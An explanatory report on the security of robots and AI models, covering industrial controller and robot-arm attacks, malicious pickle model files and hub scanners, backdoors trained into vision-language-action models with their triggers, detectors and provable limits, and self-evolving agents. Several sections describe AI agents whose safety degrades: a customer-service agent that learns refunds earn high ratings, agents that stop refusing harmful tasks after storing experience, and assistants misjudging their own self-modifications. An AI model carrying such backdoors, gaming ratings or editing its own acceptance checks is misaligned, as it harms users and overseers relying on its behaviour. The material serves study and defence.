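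The intruders had reached the plant from one of the wind farms. Equipment at both sites communicated with the grid operator over a private mobile network, which allowed devices at different companies to connect to one another. They got into the plant's own network through a device there that still had its factory password, and spent a week exploring before they acted.

Contractors were working at the plant that day, and its managers first assumed that a contractor had made a mistake. Staff restored the controllers to their factory settings and reloaded the control programs from backups while the intruders were still in the network. No customers lost heat or electricity. The reset deleted the controllers' logs, and Siemens confirmed that nobody could recover them.

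A built-in stop command thus affected a physical process more than corrupted firmware did at the farms. The consequences depended more on what the controller was running than on whether the intruders loaded code. Checking every piece of new software would not have protected the plant against someone who could send ordinary commands.

### Experiments on an industrial robot arm

To make a machine move harmfully, an intruder usually has to understand how it moves. *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues, 2017) explored this with an ABB IRB140, a six-jointed arm that lifts up to 6 kg and works inside a cage.

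Researchers found several ways to take over a robot's main computer from the factory network. Its software contained fixed passwords, and programming errors let them run their own code on it. The robot also accepted unsigned firmware, including the software for its teach pendant, the handheld screen an operator uses to control the arm. The researchers then described five kinds of attack and tested parts of them.

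| What the intruder changes | Possible physical effect | How far the researchers went |
|---|---|---|
| Control settings that govern how motors correct errors | Inaccurate or unstable movement | Ran the robot and measured its path |
| The robot's state on the operator's screen | Someone approaches a robot that can move | Put a false display on the real pendant |
| The robot's actual state, such as manual or automatic mode | The arm moves at full speed beside a person | Found evidence in the code of another ABB robot |
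| The program for the task | Defective products | Gained the necessary access but reported no altered product |
| Calibration data for the joints | Erratic movement and damage to the arm | Prepared the files but did not start the robot |

The path experiment interfered with feedback control. The controller measures how far a joint is from where it should be, and part of its correction is proportional to that error:

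correction = gain × error

Suppose a joint needs a correction of 10 units to keep up with its planned movement. With a gain of 10 units per degree, an error of 1 degree produces that correction. If someone halves the gain, the error has to reach 2 degrees before the motor pushes as hard. A real controller adds other terms that reduce the error, so the error does not exactly double.

Quarta and colleagues halved this gain for one joint and programmed the arm to move in a straight line. The arm strayed from its normal path by less than 2 mm. That is unlikely to hurt a bystander, but it could ruin a machined part or weaken a weld, and an operator might not notice. The researchers showed that altered settings can make the arm inaccurate, but they did not make a faulty part. The claim that a weak weld might later injure a car's passengers is a plausible extrapolation.

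These settings were in files that ABB had scrambled to prevent tampering, but the robot's firmware contained everything the researchers needed to unscramble them. As with the warehouse robot's speed limit, an intruder could change how the robot moved without altering its task program.

The researchers modified the teach pendant to show manual mode with the motors off when the robot was actually in automatic mode with the motors on. An intruder could have set the robot moving, and a worker who trusted the screen might have entered the cage. Nobody did so during the experiment, so it does not show how often workers would be deceived. This robot had an emergency stop with its own electrical connection to a safety board that users could not reprogram, so a worker with enough time to react could still have stopped the arm.

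Robots that rely on software for such protections are more exposed. ABB's YuMi works beside people without a cage, and some versions of its controller switched between manual and automatic mode entirely in software. Quarta and colleagues concluded from YuMi's code that an intruder could change the mode without the operator's knowledge, but they had no YuMi to test this on. The altered transport robot in *Cybersecurity in Robotics* no longer stopped for obstacles, which is more direct evidence of danger to people.

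The calibration attack could have destroyed the arm. A controller uses calibration data to convert a sensor's reading into a joint's true angle. If an intruder shifts the calibration by 10 degrees, a joint in the right place appears to be 10 degrees off, and the motor drives it out of position. The researchers expected extreme values to make the arm collide with itself or force its motors past their limits.

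The researchers prepared the altered files but never started the robot with them, because the robot and its installation had cost about $75,000 and the safety rules did not allow experiments with such unpredictable results. They showed the files to a laboratory technician who normally operated the robot, and he or she agreed that the effects would be destructive, though an expert's opinion is weaker evidence than a test. The researchers also examined the code that supervises the arm's speed and position, and found only checks that an intruder with control of the main computer could bypass.

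ABB patched or mitigated all the flaws that the researchers reported, so their findings do not describe a fully updated ABB robot today. Other makers use a similar design, but Quarta and colleagues caution that their robots do not necessarily have the same flaws. Factories may be slow to install a fix, since it can mean halting production and risking a new fault. The researchers also surveyed people who work with industrial robots, and about 30% of the 20 who replied said that their robots were accessible from the internet, though this sample is too small to show how common such access is.

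### Walking robots from Unitree

The Chinese company Unitree makes four-legged and humanoid robots cheap enough for many researchers to buy and take apart. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that on 20 September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1.

The fault was in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to give a new robot its Wi-Fi details. Unitree had built fixed encryption keys into the software, and Makris had published them in July. The robot also did not check the Wi-Fi details it received, so an intruder within Bluetooth range could make it run commands with full privileges and change anything on it.

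The demonstration that Makris and Finisterre published only restarts the robot. They say an intruder could do much more, such as install hidden software that runs at every start and prevent the owner from loading new firmware. The claim about hidden software is easy to believe because the intruder's code runs with full privileges. They also say that an infected robot could find and infect others nearby without human help. This is a stronger claim, and restarting one robot does not test it. If it is true, a fleet is at greater risk than a robot in someone's home, because its robots are within range of one another all day.

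The researchers first contacted Unitree in May and say it stopped responding in July. On 29 September, Unitree announced that it had completed "the majority of the fixes" and would send them out soon. A wireless update might not fix a robot if an intruder had already blocked new firmware on it.

*Beyond Model Jailbreak* (Huang, Li and colleagues, December 2025) describes ten weaknesses in the Go2. It too reports a fixed encryption key for the Bluetooth connection, this time found by examining Unitree's phone app. The researchers may have examined software that predated the September fixes, so the finding does not prove that those fixes failed.

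The phone app had another weakness, which an attacker could exploit without changing the robot's software. The app passed movement commands to the robot without checking which program on the phone had sent them. A malicious program could therefore make the robot walk, much as the intruders in Poland stopped a turbine with a command its controllers already supported.

The most lasting of the ten weaknesses was in the robot's hardware. Huang and colleagues could copy all the software stored on the Go2's main computer by connecting to it through USB, without a password. They report that someone could use the same connection to write altered software back, and that the robot does not enforce secure boot, which might have blocked that software from running. Changes made this way would survive a restart, unlike TRITON's. Repairing the Bluetooth software would not fix this weakness.

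An intruder needs physical access to the robot to use the USB connection. That excludes most strangers, but not a repair shop, a previous owner or a customer who rents the robot for a weekend. The next user would have no reliable way to tell that the software had changed.

As evidence of this weakness, Huang and colleagues present a copy of the robot's stored software, not a change in how the robot moved. Someone who wanted the Go2 to injure a person would still have to write control software that kept it upright and directed it at a target. Making it fall over would take far less skill, and a fall on a staircase might be enough to injure someone.

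## How can a downloaded AI model carry unauthorised behaviour?

A downloaded AI model can save an intruder the work of breaking into a robot and writing control software for it, because the developer installs the model and it can already control the robot's movements.

Someone who publishes a model can hide unauthorised behaviour in the file's code or in its weights, the numbers that determine what the model outputs. Some file formats can contain program code that runs as soon as someone opens the file. This code can steal passwords or take over the computer, but a scanner can often find it. Other files contain only weights, but someone may have trained them so that the model behaves differently when a particular object or phrase appears. Researchers call this hidden behaviour a backdoor, and the object or phrase its trigger. On a robot, the model's output is movement, so a backdoor can change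 how the robot moves. A scanner that looks for malicious code won't find this kind of backdoor, because the file contains no code.

### Why opening a model file can run a program

Most developers train models in Python, a programming language with a built-in saving format called pickle. Pickle can save almost any Python object because it stores instructions for rebuilding the object along with the data. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the program that reads a pickle file as a small virtual machine that carries out the file's instructions one after another.

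One kind of instruction fetches a Python function by name, and another calls it. In a legitimate file, the function might read a block of numbers and arrange them in a table. But the format doesn't restrict which function a file can name, so a malicious file can name the one that passes commands to the operating system, and the loader will call it. This can happen before the model has processed any images. The command runs with all the permissions of the program that opened the file, so on an engineer's workstation it may reach every robot the workstation serves.

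Weights-only formats address this problem. Hugging Face released one, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file lists the name and dimensions of each table of weights, followed by the numbers, which the loader copies into memory. The format has no instruction that an attacker could use to call a function. A programming error in the loader could still be dangerous, but Kellas and colleagues consider the format secure and cite independent audits.

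Developers have been slow to abandon pickle. In March 2025, 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained a pickle model, and 21% offered no other format. Projects that convert their models often keep the pickle file alongside the new one for older programs.

The loader in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, now restricts pickle by default, allowing only functions on a short list. When Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, 15.4% contained a model that this loader would reject. The developers of flair, a text-analysis library, turned off the restriction so that users could load flair's models.

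A model with weights in a safe format, such as safetensors, can still bring code with it. New model designs often need a Python program that describes how the weights fit together, and developers publish this program alongside the weights. Users who turn on an option called *trust_remote_code* let their computer download and run the program, and the safe weight format does not protect them from it. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) analysed around 45,000 repositories with custom code on five platforms. It describes how an attacker could copy a popular model, add malicious code and publish the result as an improved version. An attacker who took over a respected developer's account could alter the original.

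### What scanners find on model hubs

Hugging Face scans pickle files with PickleScan. Like several other scanners, it reads the file without running it and looks for functions on a list of dangerous ones. An attacker can get past such a scanner by using an unlisted function that does the same job, or by compressing the file in a way the scanner cannot read.

*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) presents ModelShield, a tool that loads and runs each model in a separate process and records the process's requests to the operating system. It compares these requests with 195 attack patterns. One pattern is reading a file of login keys, connecting to an outside address and sending data there.

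ModelShield scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between 25 March and 5 May 2026 and found 41 malicious ones. All 41 were among the 105,000 models from Hugging Face, a rate of about one in 2,600. Ali and Case classify only two of them as real-world malware. One was presented as a language model that should have had about 300 megabytes of weights, but its main file was 10.2 kilobytes. When loaded, it tried to give an outsider a command line on the user's computer. It was downloaded 108 times in three days, and none of the platform's scanners detected it. The other collected information about the user's computer and sent it to outside addresses.

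Ali and Case also ran four existing scanners, which caught between 29% and 93% of the 41 models. A separate set of 336 models, which Kellas and colleagues had assembled, shows how often each tool raises a false alarm.

| Tool | Malicious models caught, of 41 on Hugging Face | Malicious models caught, of 84 in the test set | Harmless models rejected, of 252 in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 | 75 | 16 |
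| PickleScan | 23 | 79 | 16 |
| Fickling | 33 | 2 | 252 |
| ModelAudit | 38 | 82 | 91 |
| PickleBall | Not tested | 84 | 51 |
| ModelShield | 41 | 47 | 0 |

A scanner's success depends heavily on the files in the sample. Fickling caught 80% of the malicious models on Hugging Face but only 2% of those in the test set, where it could not read PyTorch's archive files. ModelShield's perfect score on the 41 models means little, because those are the models it found. For a fairer check, Ali and Case ran the other scanners on 10,000 of the models. The scanners flagged 565, but manual inspection confirmed only eight as malicious, five of which ModelShield had found.

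ModelShield can only catch code that does something harmful during monitoring. Of the 37 malicious models it missed in the test set, 23 did nothing harmful when run, for example only printing a message. Four others were written for Windows, while ModelShield runs on Linux. Code that waits for a certain date or input could also escape detection. Ali and Case therefore recommend using ModelShield with scanners that read the model file.

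PickleBall, Kellas and colleagues' tool, uses a list of permitted functions instead of forbidden ones. It analyses the library that produced a model, works out which functions a genuine model from that library needs, and blocks all others. It blocked every malicious model in the test set, including any that used a trick nobody had listed. But it also refused to load 51 of the 252 harmless models, about one in five. Developers whose models won't load have a strong reason to turn the tool off, as flair's developers did with PyTorch's protection.

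Malicious uploads continued after the main scan. By 19 August, Ali and Case had scanned another 224,164 Hugging Face models and found 105 more malicious ones, two of which they classify as real-world malware.

Even a correct warning helps only if developers act on it. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched the code of open-source projects for 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public security database had flagged as unsafe, and found 3,757 of them named there. None of the common ways that code used the models included a check of where the model came from. A flag does not prove that a model is malicious. The scanners' many false alarms suggest that some of these developers were right to keep using the models, but developers who get used to ignoring false alarms will also ignore real ones.

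### How someone trains a backdoor into the weights

Training adjusts a model's weights until its outputs are close to the desired ones. For a robot, the desired outputs usually come from demonstrations, in which a person steers the arm through a task while a computer records the camera images and movements. The loss measures how far the model's movements are from the demonstrated ones, and training makes it as small as possible.

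To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds a second goal. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, write the combined loss in this form:

L = average of ℓ(f(x), y) over clean examples + λ × average of ℓ(f(x′), y*) over triggered examples

Here *f* is the model, *x* is a normal camera image and instruction, and *y* is the correct action. The input *x′* contains the trigger, and *y\** is the attacker's chosen action. The function ℓ measures the distance between two actions, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The first term is small when the model behaves normally without the trigger, and the second is small when the model outputs *y\** in response to the trigger. A large network can usually make both terms small.

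The result is an ordinary file of numbers. The publisher's signature can show who released it, but not what the model will do when a blue cup appears on the table. Normal testing is also unlikely to reveal the behaviour. If a warehouse tests a model in 10,000 different scenes, and the trigger occurs by chance in one scene in a million, the probability that the tests include the trigger is about 1%. If it does appear, the testers will see one failure in 10,000 trials and may not investigate.

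The person who trains the model may not know about the backdoor. Robot developers share recorded demonstrations to save work, so a stranger who contributes a few altered recordings can influence a model that an honest company trains and publishes. The company then has permission to install the model on its robots, even though nobody authorised the backdoor behaviour.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg demonstrated this kind of attack in *BadNets* (2017). They trained a network to recognise US traffic signs, with a backdoor that made it classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign when the stop sign had a small sticker on it. The backdoor worked on a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note attached.

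A traffic-sign network gives one answer per image, whereas a robot arm makes hundreds of small movements to complete a task, and each movement changes what its camera sees. Buyers also usually fine-tune a robot model, which means training it further on demonstrations from their own workplace, and this can erase a backdoor. When Zhou and colleagues applied the BadNets method to a robot model and then fine-tuned it on clean data, the attack success rate in simulation averaged only 7.8%. Their own method, which puts the backdoor in parts of the network that fine-tuning barely changes, averaged 95.3%.

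### Backdoors on real robot arms

Most of the recent experiments use vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. One model can do many tasks, so a developer can download and adapt it instead of programming each movement.

*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) describes a test with a six-jointed arm and four tasks, such as putting a toy apple in a bowl. About 1% of the training demonstrations contained the backdoor. The trigger was an extra blue cup on the table, which was supposed to make the arm ignore its instruction and put the cup on a white plate. The arm did so in 46 of 80 trials. In another 26, it did neither this nor the task it had been given. Without the cup, it completed its task in 48 of 80 trials.

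Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, used a cheaper robot arm, with a word as the trigger. They trained the arm to place a Lego brick on a black square. After training that included three altered demonstrations among 320 normal ones, the trigger word made the arm move to a fixed position and stay there. The arm completed the task in none of the 90 trials with the word in the instruction and in about half of the trials without it.

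The experimenters also tried the trigger word on a model with no backdoor, a control that many other experiments lack. The model's success rate fell from about 50% to 27.8%, so an unfamiliar word evidently disrupts this model by itself. The backdoor accounts only for the further fall from 27.8% to zero.

In *TrustVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor that makes a robot arm fail at its task when a purple block is in view. The arm had to put strawberries in a bowl in one task and stack blocks in another. With the purple block in view, it succeeded in only 1 of 30 attempts at each task.

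| Test | Instructed task completed without the trigger | Instructed task completed with the trigger | Attacker's chosen task completed with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* | 48 of 80 | 8 of 80 | 46 of 80 |
| Bühler and Schutera, three altered demonstrations | About half of 30 | 0 of 90 | No separate task |
| Fu and colleagues, strawberries | 17 of 30 | 1 of 30 | No separate task |
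| Fu and colleagues, blocks | 28 of 30 | 1 of 30 | No separate task |

These backdoors were much better at stopping the robot from doing its job than at making it do another one, so the attack success rate depends on what counts as success. In the blue cup experiment, it was 57.5% if success means putting the cup on the plate, but 90% if it means any failure of the instructed task. In an earlier test in *AttackVLA* (2025), the trigger was meant to make an arm throw fried chicken into a rubbish bin or put it on a plate, and this also worked about half the time.

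Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored model on clean data and then tested it on a real robot arm. The 79.8% they report measures how much the trigger reduced success at the instructed task, not how often the arm completed an action the attacker chose. The result shows that a buyer cannot rely on fine-tuning to remove a backdoor.

Several of these robots often fail even without a trigger, which makes them poor weapons but also helps hide the attack. An owner who expects a robot arm to drop two objects in five will not suspect a backdoor when it drops another.

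*TrapVLA* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) exploits this. The trigger is an ordinary phrase at the start of an instruction, such as "From the robot's perspective". It causes a mistake that the attacker has chosen but that looks natural, such as closing the gripper too early or letting go of an object a little to one side of its destination. Dropping a cup to one side of a shelf does little harm, but the same mistake with a container of acid could injure someone. Because the phrase is ordinary, a user could also set off the backdoor by accident.

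A backdoor can also make a robot carry out the wrong task competently. *TMT* (2026) reports tests of such an attack on a real robot arm that picked up objects and put them down elsewhere. A physical object triggers the attack, which redirects the robot towards a goal the attacker chose. Each movement may look normal, because reaching for the wrong object is much the same as reaching for the right one. Other backdoors change a single movement, and *TMT* gives the hypothetical example of a robot suddenly dropping a knife.

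Researchers planted all of these backdoors themselves and tested them on their own robots. The experiments show that a trigger in the real world can change what a robot arm does, despite camera noise and changing positions. They do not measure how often anyone has tried this on a robot in use. Such attempts would be hard to count because a successful backdoor can look like an ordinary fault.

### Catching a backdoor while the robot works

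Fu and colleagues' defence, also called TrustVLA, monitors the model's internal calculations as the robot works. A measure of the model's uncertainty normally varies across the camera image, but in the attacks they studied, the trigger made it almost uniform. When TrustVLA detects this change, it temporarily covers small patches of the image, one after another, until the measure returns to normal. It then paints over the responsible patch with something resembling the background and passes the repaired image to the model. If covering patches makes no difference, the system enters a fail-safe mode.

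On the real arm, the defence recovered most of the performance lost to the trigger. With the trigger present, the defence raised successes from 1 to 15 in 30 attempts with strawberries and from 1 to 24 in 30 with blocks. Without the trigger, the same backdoored model had succeeded 17 times with strawberries and 28 times with blocks.

The backdoor also weakened the model. A version without it completed the strawberry task 26 times in 30, compared with 17 for the backdoored version. Someone with both versions might have noticed the difference, but people who download a model usually have nothing to compare it with.

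TrustVLA did much worse against an attack that gives the robot a different goal. In simulated tests for *TMT*, it detected every run with the kind of backdoor it was built to detect. But when the backdoor redirected the robot to another goal, TrustVLA detected only 18% of the triggered runs and raised false alarms in 51% of the normal ones. On a real arm, it detected none. The team behind a rival detector ran these tests, so an independent repeat would be useful. Still, the result makes sense, because a robot that steadily pursues the wrong goal may not produce the internal disturbance that TrustVLA relies on.

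The rival detector learns what the model's internal calculations look like in normal runs and raises an alarm when they differ. In the simulated tests with redirected goals, it caught 83% of triggered runs, with false alarms in about 9% of normal ones. On the real arm, it caught every triggered run with no false alarms, across two tasks with 30 runs each.

The robot test was probably too easy to show which detector is best. A much simpler method from 2018, which used only the robot's own state, also achieved a perfect score, although it had caught fewer than 1% of the triggered runs in simulation. The new detector also needs a confirmed backdoor incident on a familiar task to identify which part of the network to watch on unfamiliar ones, so its warnings would come too late to prevent an injury in that first incident.

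*TMT* also describes a way to remove a backdoor by further training. The defender runs a copy of the backdoored model on images without the trigger, then trains the new model to behave the same way whether or not the trigger is present. In simulation, this raised the success rate with the trigger present from almost zero to more than 92%. But the method needs pairs of images with and without the trigger, so the defender must already know what the trigger is.

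### Backdoors that no practical test can find

All these detectors look for signs that known attacks leave behind. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in two situations, an attacker can avoid leaving any such signs. Each proof assumes that computers cannot solve certain mathematical problems in a reasonable time.

In one situation, the buyer can give the model inputs and see its outputs but cannot inspect its weights. The attacker adds a hidden check to an ordinary model, using digital signatures, the same mathematics that protects software updates. The check tests whether a few tiny details of the input form a valid signature for the rest of it. If they do, the model gives the answer the attacker chose, and otherwise it gives the original model's answer.

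Without the attacker's private key, finding an input that activates the backdoor is as hard as forging a signature. A buyer could run billions of tests and never find one. Seeing one triggered input doesn't help anyone construct another. This result applies to any kind of model and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption on which most computer security already relies. However, someone who can examine the network might notice the added check.

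The other situation is worse for the buyer, who has all the weights and the training data but still cannot tell an honest model from a backdoored one. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for a simple type of model that uses random Fourier features. Training starts by drawing a large set of random numbers, which stay fixed while the model learns only how to combine the features they produce. The attacker follows the training procedure exactly but draws the random numbers from a slightly different distribution. To spot the difference, the buyer would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors, which cryptographers believe is too hard for any efficient algorithm. A similar proof, based on a different hard problem, covers certain networks with one hidden layer.

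Vision-language-action models have many layers that learn together, so the proof about visible weights does not cover them. The detectors' successes also show that at least some backdoors in these models are detectable. But a clean test result does not show that a model has no backdoor, because an attacker may have used a method that the test cannot detect.

The signature method would also be hard to use through a robot's camera. It depends on exact details of the input, and a sticker on a box looks slightly different whenever the light or viewing angle changes. The attacker would probably need to alter the image inside the robot's computer, and someone with that much access may have easier ways to cause harm. An AI agent that reads text or files is more exposed, because an attacker can send it exact digits.

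The theorem leaves several defences open, including controlling how the model is trained. The buyer could supply the random numbers used in training and require a mathematical proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure. Producing such a proof for a large model would take a lot of computation, and it would not help if the training demonstrations already contained the backdoor.

Another defence is for the robot to add a little random noise to each camera image, run the model several times and average the results. If the correct action changes only gradually as the image changes, the average will stay close to it, while the noise will destroy a signature hidden in tiny details. Noise that small would not hide a blue cup. More noise might, but it would also make everything else harder for the robot to see.

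Defenders can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved this in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) for problems whose correct answers follow certain simple mathematical patterns, such as a nearly straight-line relationship. The proof is unlikely to cover a task like picking up objects in a cluttered kitchen.

Finally, the robot's designers can limit what any model is able to do. A separate controller that caps the arm's speed and force works whether or not the weights contain a backdoor, and it needs no information about the trigger. However, it would not stop the arm from picking up a knife instead of a carrot if the movement stayed within those limits. Preventing that would require a rule about which objects the robot may touch and a way to recognise a knife. Recognising the knife usually requires another neural network, whose weights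 somebody also has to trust.

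## What if the machine keeps learning or installs software for itself?

A developer who approves a model's weights approves the machine as it is that day. Some machines keep adjusting their weights as they work. AI agents can also write notes that guide their later decisions, build their own tools and download programs from strangers. After a month of this, a machine may be running software that nobody has checked, even though its owner permitted every step.

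### One learning step changes the hash

Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeats one small correction:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L

Here θ(t) is the full list of weights after *t* steps, and L is the loss, or error, on the latest data. The gradient ∇L measures how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. Subtracting it moves every weight in the direction that reduces the loss. The learning rate η, a small number, sets the size of the step.

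Suppose the warehouse robot uses a neural network to tell pallets from people, and its maker has tested and signed the weights θ(0). The robot mistakes a pallet in shiny film for a person and updates its weights to correct the error. If one weight is 0.5000, its gradient is 0.2 and the learning rate is 0.001, the new weight is 0.5000 − 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.4998. The robot will probably behave almost exactly as before, but the weights file now has a completely different hash, so the maker's signature no longer matches it. A robot that checks this signature at every start would not run the next morning.

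The designer could leave the weights out of the check, like the speed limit in the unsigned settings file. The robot would then start normally after one learning step, after a million, or after an intruder had replaced the weights. A hash can show that a file has changed, but not whether the change is an improvement.

The maker can still sign everything that exists before the robot leaves the factory: the starting weights, the learning algorithm, the learning rate and any limits on how far the weights may move. The later behaviour doesn't exist yet. Adding up the first *T* steps shows why:

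θ(T) = θ(0) − η(∇L(0) + ∇L(1) + … + ∇L(T−1))

Each gradient depends on what the robot's camera recorded at that step. Two robots with the same signed algorithm will end up with different weights if one works in a cold store and the other among furniture. A valid signature on the algorithm can help show that both robots learned in the approved way, but what they learned may still be dangerous.

### Ways to keep an approval meaningful

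The simplest remedy is to freeze the weights. The hash stays valid and the tests still apply, but the robot will keep mistaking shiny pallets for people until the maker sends an update.

Alternatively, the robots can collect data, and the maker's engineers can use it to train a new version on the company's servers, test it, sign it and send it out. Each version has its own hash and its own approval, and engineers can inspect the data before training on it. This approach is slower, and every version needs a full round of testing. Some medical-device rules reduce that burden by letting a regulator approve planned model changes in advance.

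A maker who wants the robot to learn on site can limit how far its weights move from the approved ones. For example, the program could cap the length of every gradient at *c*. With a learning rate of η, the weights can then move at most ηcT in *T* steps. If the learning rate is 0.001 and the cap is 1, a thousand steps move them by at most 1, and the robot could then stop learning until someone tests it again.

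Distance between weights is a poor guide to differences in behaviour. Suppose the robot stops whenever its network estimates a probability above 0.50 that a person is ahead. A tiny change in the weights could lower one estimate from 0.51 to 0.49, and the robot would keep going. Limits on what the machine does, such as a speed cap in a separate controller, are easier to interpret. Runtime assurance, in which a simple monitor takes over before a complex controller leaves a safe region, uses the same idea.

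*SAHOO* (2026) applies bounds to AI systems that improve themselves. It combines several measures of drift with explicit penalties for breaking constraints. Penalties discourage violations during learning but don't rule them out as a hard limit would, so they deserve less trust.

A limit gives little protection if the agent can edit it. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) distinguishes between what an agent can learn, its update rule, and the layer that decides which changes to accept. It argues that monitoring and sandboxes are incomplete protection while the agent controls those parts. An agent that can rewrite its acceptance rule can switch it off, as TRITON did with the Tricon's firmware check. The maker should therefore sign that rule and store it where the agent cannot write.

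Finally, the operator can keep checkpoints, which are saved copies of the machine's earlier states. Restoring one undoes bad learning, provided somebody notices the problem and knows which copy predates it. The checkpoint must include everything that changes, because restoring last month's weights won't help if the problem is in the agent's notes.

### Learning that made systems less safe

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the best-known early failure. Microsoft launched it in March 2016 and designed it to learn from its conversations. Users fed it abusive material, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Vanian (2016) reports in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* that within two days of the launch the company's head of research, Peter Lee, had apologised for Tay's "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets". Tay also repeated users' words on request, so outsiders cannot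 tell how much of the abuse it had learned.

Recent experiments give better evidence because they test the same system before and after it learns. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested several language models that had trained themselves by inventing programming problems and solving them. Every model became less safe, although the problems contained nothing openly harmful. When the researchers tracked safety over 200 training steps, it declined gradually. Safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before it trained itself.

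Researchers saw a similar change in SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer through its screen and picks its own practice tasks. It refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before training on those tasks, but did neither afterwards. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports that the share of test tasks in which SEAgent completed an unsafe action rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. The survey treats it as an open question whether a system can preserve its own safety through repeated changes with no human involved.

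### Frozen weights do not freeze behaviour

Many agents learn by storing text. After a task, the agent writes a short lesson in a file, and before a similar task, a program retrieves the lesson and adds it to the model's input. This leaves the weights and their approved hash unchanged, so freezing the weights would not have prevented the next group of failures.

Shao and colleagues let a coding agent store strategies while it fixed software bugs, then asked it for harmful code. With the stored strategies, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat the stored strategies as references and make its own decision raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

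The decline can also be sudden. The same researchers simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until it collapsed at round 60. Logs showed that the agent had recently received a high rating after refunding a customer with an unreasonable request, and had then begun to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings. One simulation with ten test requests is too little to show how often this happens, but it shows that a test result can go out of date after one bad experience, and that a log of those experiences helps the operator choose a checkpoint.

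Storing lessons also lengthens the model's input, and a model might follow its safety instructions less reliably when the input is long, whatever the input contains. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation with simulated household robots in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. The agents stored experience only from harmless tasks, then received harmful instructions. In a control test, the researchers removed the stored experience and lengthened the ordinary instructions by the same amount.

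| Model | Harmful household tasks carried out, no stored experience | With longer instructions only | With stored experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.2% | 23.4% | 27.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 30.1% | 26.8% | 36.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.5% | 24.5% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.3% | 22.7% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.6% | 16.0% | 24.5% |

Longer instructions alone had little effect on safety or even improved it, so the content of the stored experience was responsible for the unsafe behaviour. When Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which an agent had switched from safe to unsafe, they found that the lessons mostly described how to complete tasks. A note on how to light a stove, for example, could also help a robot start a fire. In about a quarter of GPT-4o's household cases, the experience had only corrected the format of the agent's output. This let the agent finish tasks it had previously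 failed, so some of its earlier safety had come from its inability to complete them.

Also storing examples of refusals reduced the harm, but the agents then refused harmless requests too. A warehouse owner might well remove a safeguard that stops the robot from doing ordinary work.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of personal assistants that were identical except that one could revise its instructions, memory or tools. The researchers searched for safety tests that only the revised assistant would fail. Across all the tests they tried during the search, the revised assistants failed 1,105 of 3,435 times (32%) and the unchanged ones 833 times (24%). In the final 720 tests, the revised assistants failed 316 times and the unchanged ones never failed, but the search exaggerated this difference. Both results come from a search for failures, so they are not rates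 for everyday use.

Assistants caused the most trouble when they revised their own tools. One built a tool that hid private details only if the tool's user asked, when it should have hidden them by default. Das and colleagues also built a monitor that reads an assistant's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It did much worse when the fault was in a tool, because an assistant can reason sensibly and then run a program that leaks data.

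Das and colleagues' assistants completed 47% of the final test tasks after revising themselves, compared with 36% for the unchanged ones. But agents assess their own progress poorly. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), GPT-4o revised itself over 101 rounds, and a blind judge could not tell its accepted changes from the versions they replaced at any of 20 sampled points. The judge rated GPT-5.1's changes worse more often than better. The models accepted changes after a single test conversation, without accounting for chance. Whether to keep a change should depend on an independent test with many conversations.

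### Packages that do not exist

An agent can also change a machine's software by installing code that someone else wrote. Programmers share code in packages, and the two largest registries of packages are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A short command downloads and installs a package by name, and the package can run code during installation. Anyone with an email address can publish to either registry, and neither reviews a newcomer's first upload.

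Language models sometimes invent plausible names for software packages that don't exist. An attacker can register one of these names and upload malicious code under it. The next agent that invents the same name will install the attacker's package. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

For a paper at the 2025 USENIX Security conference, Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models and found that commercial models invented 5.2% of the package names they mentioned, compared with 21.7% for open models. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) repeated the measurement on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026.

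| Model | Invented names, as a share of names mentioned | Code samples with at least one invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% |
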